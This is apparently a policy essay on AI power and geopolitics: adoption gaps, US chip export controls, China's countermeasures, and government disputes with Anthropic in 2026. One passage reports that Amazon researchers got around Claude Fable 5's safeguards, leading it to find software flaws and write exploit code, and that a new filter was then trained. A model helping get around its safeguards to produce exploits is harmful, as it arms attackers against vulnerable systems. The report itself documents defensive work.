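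Population size still matters. The United States has more than three times as many AI users as France, despite a lower rate of use, because it has about five times as many people of working age. The UAE's high rate of AI use won't make it a great power because its population is too small, just as Switzerland's high income hasn't made it one.

The gap in AI adoption between rich and poor regions is growing. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South, reaching 24.7 percent of working-age people in the North and 14.1 percent in the South.

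These figures count someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as someone who works with one all day. Anthropic measures how much people use its Claude models. It found that in September 2025, Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected for its population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. The average person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much as the average person in India.

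Six months later, the 20 countries with the most use per person accounted for 48 percent of all per-person use, up from 45 percent, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026). Within the United States the gap narrowed, with the top ten states' share falling from 40 to 38 percent. Ding's theory would predict roughly this pattern, since American states share universities, employers and a labour market, which countries mostly don't. But income could also explain it, since GDP per person accounts for much of the difference between countries (Anthropic, 2026).

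None of this reveals much about China, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of the country. China's official internet agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. That is higher than Microsoft's estimate for the United States, but the methods differ too much for a fair comparison.

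Individual use also matters less to Ding's argument than use by firms. Even in the EU, a rich region, only 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

The Chinese government has made wide adoption an official goal. Its "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council announced in August 2025, aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and other fields. It targets more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. This policy is close to what Ding would advise. But the historian Victor Seow, another of his reviewers, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. Local officials who have to meet a target have a reason to overstate it.

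China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need little AI, but a factory that already has robots, sensors and technicians can add AI more easily. This advantage may not extend beyond manufacturing. Japan led the world in industrial robots in the 1980s, and Ding attributes its later failure to computers doing too little for its service industries.

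### How much organisations have to change

Even heavy use of AI may add little to a country's output. Programmers are a useful guide because they adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan.

Poor code doesn't seem to be the main reason. Another 2026 study, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers whose firm had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. A more likely reason is that faster coding doesn't speed up the other steps, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and finding customers.

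Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the world much as electricity did, over decades. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained much more after rebuilding their factories around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI slowly too, because mistakes there can do serious harm and the law requires caution.

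They also distinguish using AI from depending on it. In a US survey from August 2024, about 40 percent of adults said they used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If adoption takes decades, having better models a few months early is worth very little, and a country has plenty of time to train engineers and reform its institutions.

The main reply is that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, need less reorganisation than electric motors did. An agent can read the same documents and use the same software as an office worker, so an employer can give it a job without rebuilding the office. New firms can also start with agents and take customers from older ones that refuse to change. Wei and Solingen raise the related possibility that AI could drive its own spread because it replaces workers so quickly.

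If agents can do an engineer's work, they would also weaken Ding's argument. A country short of AI engineers could rent agents instead, so its skill infrastructure would matter less. Its chip supply would then limit how many agents it could run. The United States has most of the chips, so it would have a very large workforce of agents, and the country with the best AI might become the most powerful after all. Compounding growth could then widen its lead.

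The programming studies count against that reply for now. Programmers work almost entirely on computers and can often test the results at once, so their work should be easier than most for agents to do. If 180 percent more coding activity produces only 30 percent more releases, nurses and judges are unlikely to see faster gains. But these studies mostly cover firms that gave AI to existing staff, so they can't rule out much larger gains at firms that agents run from the start.

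### Does cheap AI help the weak more than the strong?

A weak state can hurt a strong state even without a productive economy. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, examines whether advanced AI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive capabilities to more actors. Cheap weapons already provide some support for the second possibility.

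The American aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost more than $13 billion, while a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million. An enemy could therefore fire thousands of missiles for the price of the ship. When Gady raised this point, Mauro Gilli accepted it but replied that strong states can also impose costs on their rivals. The American B-1 bomber, for example, forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences. China has plenty of missiles but still builds its own carriers.

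The Gillis predicted the effect of drones less well. They argued that reliable drones were hard to build, easy to counter and of little use without a communications network that most countries lacked. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said earlier talk of imminent drone wars looked "surreal". After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies came to use millions of small drones. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country on trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20.

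Cheap motors and cameras explain most of this, but AI helps when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

Drones helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army, but Russia soon had huge numbers of them too. Ukraine's raid on the bombers gave it limited power in Dahl's sense, because the raid did great damage without making Russia withdraw. Many of the motors, batteries and cameras in both sides' drones came from China, which can refuse to sell them. A weapon that narrows the gap between two enemies can therefore add to the power of the country that supplies its parts.

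Cyber attacks need even less hardware. A good model lets a small group attempt what once took a skilled team, and an attacker needs to find only one way in. But a software company can defend its product by searching all the source code with AI before selling it, and it may get a restricted model months before attackers have anything as good. A state with little computer infrastructure has less to lose from cyber attacks than one whose banks and power stations are all online.

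Defenders benefit from these advantages only if users install the repairs. A large bank can install them within days, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff may take months or never do it, and poor countries have many such hospitals. Open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber skills by about half a year, so defenders have roughly that long to fix the flaws the leading models find before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones.

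## How do export controls change who can use AI chips?

The United States can decide who buys most of the world's AI chips, even though factories in Taiwan make most of them. American companies design the chips, and US export law also covers many goods that foreigners make with American technology. Washington has used that law since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China, and since November 2026 to restrict whom data centres in other countries may serve.

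### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of power weaponised interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

Farrell and Newman argue that, over time, most traffic in a network comes to pass through a few hubs. A new bank, for example, gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, without intending them as weapons, but the government of the country where a hub is located can give it orders.

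A government can use a hub to cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or to watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. The United States and its allies have done both with SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment instructions. American investigators searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012. The US government also watched a great deal of internet traffic, but it had no legal means of ordering American companies to cut other countries off.

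Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. The European Union had authority over SWIFT, but its financial regulation was so fragmented that the EU could act only when all its members agreed on sanctions.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, theorists of interdependence, expected such inequalities to shrink as new connections filled the gaps in a network. Farrell and Newman expect hubs to last, because leaving one is worthwhile only if many others leave too. They accept that some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no state can easily control who gets it.

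AI chips are much easier to control than oil. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent.

The United States also has the legal authority and institutions to control chip exports. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC uses American tools, so the rule covers the advanced chips it makes in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets an export licence.

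An export ban on chips takes years to have its full effect, because it limits what a country can add to its stock while the chips it already has keep working. By contrast, SWIFT can cut a bank off from payments overnight.

### From the first ban to the Gulf deals

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment and software needed to make them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the ban covered the whole country because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces access to the best commercial AI. A ban on military buyers alone would therefore have achieved little.

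The ban applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were powerful but exchanged data more slowly, and legally sold them in China. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that officials put too much weight on data exchange and underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips.

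In October 2023, BIS closed this loophole by basing its limits mainly on processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip, to stay below the new limits.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended controls to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy hardly any. All other countries, including India, Poland and the Gulf states, faced limits on their purchases. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

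The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, after protests from the industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Trump visited the Gulf that same month and announced large AI deals there. The biggest is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* puts the expected cost at more than $30 billion. The campus will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving the Emirati company G42 and foreign partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain aims to have more than six gigawatts of data centres by 2034.

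At OpenAI's rate of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, five gigawatts would power about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times as many as there were in China. Stargate UAE alone would hold about 900,000.

These projects would spread compute to new places without giving the host countries full control over it. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE still need a US licence, which BIS normally grants, but companies on an approved list are exempt, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology partnership, and promised to protect sensitive AI technology. The US government has therefore used its position in the chip market to reward a partner as well as to punish a rival.

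US policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the Trump administration began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials, meanwhile, discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

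An H200 has as much processing power as an H100 and more than six times as much as an H20, by the measure BIS uses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that allowing H200 sales to China gives the country high-end chips it would not otherwise have and makes the controls harder to enforce. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. They wanted the United States to restrict access less so that it would remain what Farrell and Newman call a hub.

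### The rule of 16 November 2026

None of these controls clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to end these rentals, which took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

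The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, too much computing power to companies from restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The restricted countries are China, including Macau, and more than 20 others under US arms embargoes, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

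A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without triggering the licence requirement. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has 36,000 TPP, the limit is 333 chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice the new limit every year without a licence.

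To keep renting about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad without a licence, Chinese companies would have to split them into more than 1,300 separate arrangements. BIS treats data centres that share workloads as one, even if their only connection is digital, so moving the chips to different buildings would not by itself make the arrangements separate.

Suppliers also have to check who owns a data centre's customers. The rules treat a Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese, and they treat compute the same way if a company elsewhere uses it to train a model for a Chinese client, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The supplier has to collect the data centre's records of these checks and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the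 supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

A data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies after its chips are delivered, even a year later. Data centres already renting out that much have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get one.

A separate provision requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). By Legal 500's count, exports of these chips to about 45 countries now need a licence, whoever the buyer is.

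Buyers with headquarters in the United States don't need a licence in the five new countries, but the exporter has to report each shipment to BIS in a monthly filing. BIS also exempts compute used only for recommending products or posts to users, which helps shopping sites and social media companies. The rule has different consequences for data centres that may look alike:

| Example | Licence needed under the new rule? |
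|---|---|
| A French company buys 10,000 advanced chips for European customers | No |
| The French company later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm's Dutch subsidiary | Yes |
| A Malaysian company buys advanced chips for Malaysian customers | Yes |
| Microsoft buys advanced chips for Malaysian customers | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| A Chinese company rents chips in Virginia | No, because nobody has exported them |

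The last example, remote access, is a large gap in the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had not passed it by late November.

BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. Factories now generally need a licence to supply advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in Israel, a close American partner, cannot qualify as authorized and so face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

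BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its three tiers and its controls on model weights. The new rule still applies worldwide, but it depends mainly on the customer's nationality, whereas the Diffusion Rule depended mainly on the chips' destination.

BIS will decide licences for data centres with Chinese customers case by case but has not explained how, so the rule could turn out to be nearly a ban or mostly paperwork. BIS also maintains that a 2023 regulation already required a licence if a Chinese company was a data centre's main user. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Nvidia has warned its clients that at least 51 percent of their customers should come from outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*.

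The earlier controls relied on the chokepoint effect. The November rule adds something close to the panopticon effect, because suppliers have to find out who is using American chips abroad and keep records that BIS can inspect. The monthly reports will also show where each new American-owned chip in the five countries went.

### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November, four days after BIS issued the rule, Trump went much further, saying at a White House news conference, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He threatened a "tremendous tax" on any that did. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said his administration would stop a planned data centre in Finland. He argued that China would otherwise take over such sites.

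Trump also said he had not yet told his officials about the idea. He gave no rate or starting date and did not say which companies would have to pay, so it is unclear whether the tax would apply to Stargate UAE. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Trump did not say whether he would ask for its approval, according to Bragg's *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. On 22 November the tax was still a proposal, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

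Such a tax could keep more compute in the United States only if companies could build there instead, but voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by that date. Companies also build abroad because some countries require certain data to stay within their borders, and because distant servers respond more slowly. If American companies gave up those markets, foreign operators would probably buy Nvidia chips and serve the customers there instead. The chips would still be abroad, and the US government would have less control over the companies running them.

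### How much the controls slow China

The relationship between compute and capability lag gives a rough idea of what the November rule could do, though nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls.

If Chinese companies lost all the chips they rent abroad and replaced none, their compute would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million on ChinaTalk's figures. America's compute advantage would grow by a factor of 2.8/1.8, or 1.56. At the 13-fold yearly growth implied by IFP's estimates, the extra lag would be:

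log(1.56) / log(13) ≈ 0.17 years

That is about two months. But a company that rented three-quarters of its compute and lost all the rented compute would fall about six and a half months further behind.

Chinese companies will probably keep some access. They can apply for licences, stay under the limit or rent chips inside the United States while the law allows it. They can also buy from smugglers, who will earn more if a ban on renting raises the price of smuggled chips.

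Renting and smuggling can also involve the same companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The ownership checks should make such arrangements harder to hide, but they depend on the honesty of overseas resellers and data centre operators.

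The controls also give China a reason to end its reliance on American chips. Farrell and Newman point to 2018, when the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains and Beijing began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chipmakers. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the American controls aimed to keep Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than 14 or 16 nanometres.

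Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, but the controls gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought Nvidia chips. Huawei cannot serve most of these customers because restrictions on memory and manufacturing equipment hold its output to a small fraction of Nvidia's. For now, the controls limit Huawei's supply much more than they increase demand for its chips. That limit could weaken if Chinese factories learn to make enough high-bandwidth memory, and the United States would then have lost both the chip sales and its leverage over China.

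### China's countermeasures

China controls chokepoints of its own. Fishman estimates that it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. It also makes about 90 percent of rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 China restricted magnet exports in response to US tariffs, and the shortage forced Ford to temporarily close a Chicago plant the next month, according to Evli's *Mutually assured recession*.

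That October, Beijing announced a rule modeled on the American foreign direct product rule, but applied to Chinese minerals instead of American technology. Foreign companies would need China's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. China suspended the rule a month later as part of a trade truce.

Cutting off magnets can do damage faster than cutting off chips. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while a Chinese AI company that can't get new Nvidia chips can keep using its old ones. But other countries can build refineries and magnet factories in several years if they are willing to pay for them, whereas nobody has found a quick way to replace Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. China's leverage is therefore probably more useful for winning a short dispute than for keeping an advantage for decades.

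Some evidence suggests that this leverage affects American policy. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, Beijing influenced the decision without making a specific threat. The Commerce and Justice departments said, however, that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

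Fear of retaliation did not stop BIS from issuing the November rule on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), in the state-run Global Times. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. A Chinese academic quoted in the newspaper's *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* attributed the rule to domestic pressure and rivalry between US departments.

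### What other countries learn

Supply conditions can also change quickly for countries that the controls do not target. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a buyer in Malaysia faced a planned limit on its purchases, then the withdrawal of that limit, then a new licence requirement that took effect within three days. Commerce issued the requirement as an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual advance notice and public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*).

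The exemption for American buyers gives the hyperscalers an advantage in these markets. Amazon can fill a data centre in Brazil or Indonesia without waiting for a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one and may not get it. A control meant to limit China's access could increase American companies' share of compute in countries friendly to the United States.

Farrell and Newman expected states to leave a network once staying did them more harm than good. They agreed with Drezner that America's position would be most endangered if its allies left, because European allies control hubs of their own or could build alternatives. Allies have similar leverage in the chip industry because they supply lithography machines and memory, so American controls on China work only if those allies broadly cooperate. Bills in the US Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to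 match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

Most buyers currently have no alternative to US chips. Huawei cannot make enough chips for China, so it has few to sell to Malaysia or Brazil. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable US policy could benefit the UAE as companies look for more stable places to put their data centres. But Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that helps governments run AI on their own infrastructure, is still committed to Nvidia and plans to install 3,000 of its chips in Switzerland.

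## Do governments control the leading AI firms, or depend on them?

The US government does not design AI chips or train frontier models, so its power over AI in other countries depends on the companies that do. A ban on exporting Nvidia's chips works only if Nvidia obeys it. Washington shares American AI firms' leverage over foreign customers only if it can direct those firms.

### Three views of states and firms

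Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the biggest technology companies had become powers in their own right. He cited, for example, their response to the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. No government agency had told them to. Bremmer argued that these companies are close to sovereign in digital space because they write the code, own the servers and decide who may do what there. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a company that supplies models to banks, hospitals and armies also decides which requests those models refuse.

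The opposing view is that states keep the final say through law and force. Max Weber, a founder of sociology, defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and no AI company has anything comparable. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, point out that the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes. But the British government took over the company's territories in 1858, after a rebellion in India. Singh and Reuel also quote a legal scholar, Coroado, who doubts that big technology companies will replace states but thinks their wealth may let them capture or ignore political power. Legal authority gives a government little control over companies if its officials don't understand what they regulate, or fear that regulation will damage the economy.

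Singh and Reuel argue that states and firms often strengthen each other. They define power as a state's or firm's ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They distinguish four modes, based on which one acts and whether the other gains or loses power. Each mode can work through politics, economics or technology.

| Mode | Political example | Economic example | Technical example |
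|---|---|---|---|
| A firm strengthens a state | Supplies surveillance tools | Raises productivity | Makes public services more efficient |
| A firm weakens a state | Defies censorship orders | Threatens to move elsewhere | Keeps details of its models secret |
| A state strengthens a firm | Promotes it as a national champion | Pays subsidies | Gives it priority for chips or electricity |
| A state weakens a firm | Bans its products | Fines it or breaks it up | Requires outside safety tests |

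The modes can overlap. For example, a government that subsidises a company makes it richer, and may then find that it can't risk letting the company fail. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they don't measure how much power changes in each case or consider how the losing side responds. Their framework can therefore sort events but not predict who will win a dispute.

Some of Singh and Reuel's classifications are also doubtful. Their example of a firm weakening a state is Meta, whose platforms Russia used to interfere in the 2016 US election. But Russia did the interfering, and Singh and Reuel concede that it is hard to tell whether a company in Meta's position intends to undermine a state. Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022, so Meta is also an example of how easily a determined government can shut out a firm.

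### Command in China and bargaining in America

The Chinese party-state can tell its AI firms what to do. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to reflect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's models censor discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the persecution of Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan. Singh and Reuel also cite reports that Chinese agencies have built DeepSeek's models into government services and mass surveillance systems, and are exploring military uses.

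Beijing has punished much bigger companies than DeepSeek. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. The following April, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion.

But Beijing still needs the firms it commands. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting meant to encourage private business. Chinese officials and state media have presented DeepSeek as proof that the country can compete despite American export controls. The government can make the company censor its models, but that authority doesn't guarantee it enough chips.

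The Trump administration relies more on a mixture of contracts, favours and threats. It helped the companies by repealing President Biden's order on AI safety and arguing against international regulation at a summit in Paris. Trump also helped them by promoting Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.

In July 2025 Trump said he had considered breaking up Nvidia to create more competition, according to *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025). He dropped the idea after aides told him that rivals would struggle to match the company for years, so the dominance that had prompted the threat also protected Nvidia from it.

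Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, campaigned against the April 2025 ban on selling H20 chips to China. He met Trump at Mar-a-Lago and the Oval Office, testified before Congress and argued that the ban would push other countries towards Chinese chips. The administration reversed the ban within days of the Oval Office meeting. Officials linked the reversal to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, while insiders credited Huang. Either could have been decisive, so the case is weak evidence that lobbying alone can change export policy.

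American companies can also sue their government, and sometimes win. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same in a dispute with the People's Liberation Army. But a Chinese company knows roughly what Beijing will punish, while an American company's treatment may depend on whether its chief executive gets on with the president.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

At the start of 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It had also been the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

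In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept such a clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

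The next day Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". His department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which ruled differently. One law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that this didn't describe a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The other law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that Anthropic had done that by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

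The DC Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. According to the National Law Review, the ruling could reach ordinary business practices, since a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might also count as a risk.

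Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

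Hegseth could exclude Anthropic but not make it accept his clause, so his power over that choice was close to zero on Dahl's measure. The contract was small for Anthropic, whose reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the exclusion, 4,500 times the contract's value. The indirect cost could be larger, because contractors may find it hard to separate their defence work from their other business, and some may stop using Claude altogether.

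The dispute also hurt the department. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior national security officials asked the appeals court in October to reconsider, citing the department's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of the harm the exclusion could do. These officials were arguing for one side, but it is awkward for a government to call a supplier a security risk while wanting its best security product. The dispute might have gone differently if Anthropic had been the only supplier, but other American companies also make frontier models, so Hegseth could do without one of them.

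### The order of 12 June 2026

Four months after refusing Hegseth's demand, Anthropic received a much more disruptive one from the same government and obeyed it that day. The company had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

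The US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

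Anthropic said publicly that the order was a mistake. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same attack code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all releases of frontier models.

Anthropic still made concessions. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. It promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to supply staff and compute for government testing. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models,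 and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Those commitments continued after the order ended, so the government gained more than a temporary shutdown.

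The law probably explains the difference from February. A company may refuse a contract it doesn't like, but people who wilfully break export law can go to prison. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. The company might have resisted if the order had lasted for years.

The order also gave the government less control over the capability than over the company. If Anthropic's tests were right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable on Friday could have got the same help from Kimi that evening. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat its tests.

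Officials depended on companies throughout the episode. They learned of the problem from Amazon's research, and Anthropic built the fix. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, did check the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI found both extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the government needed to shut down the model.

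### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

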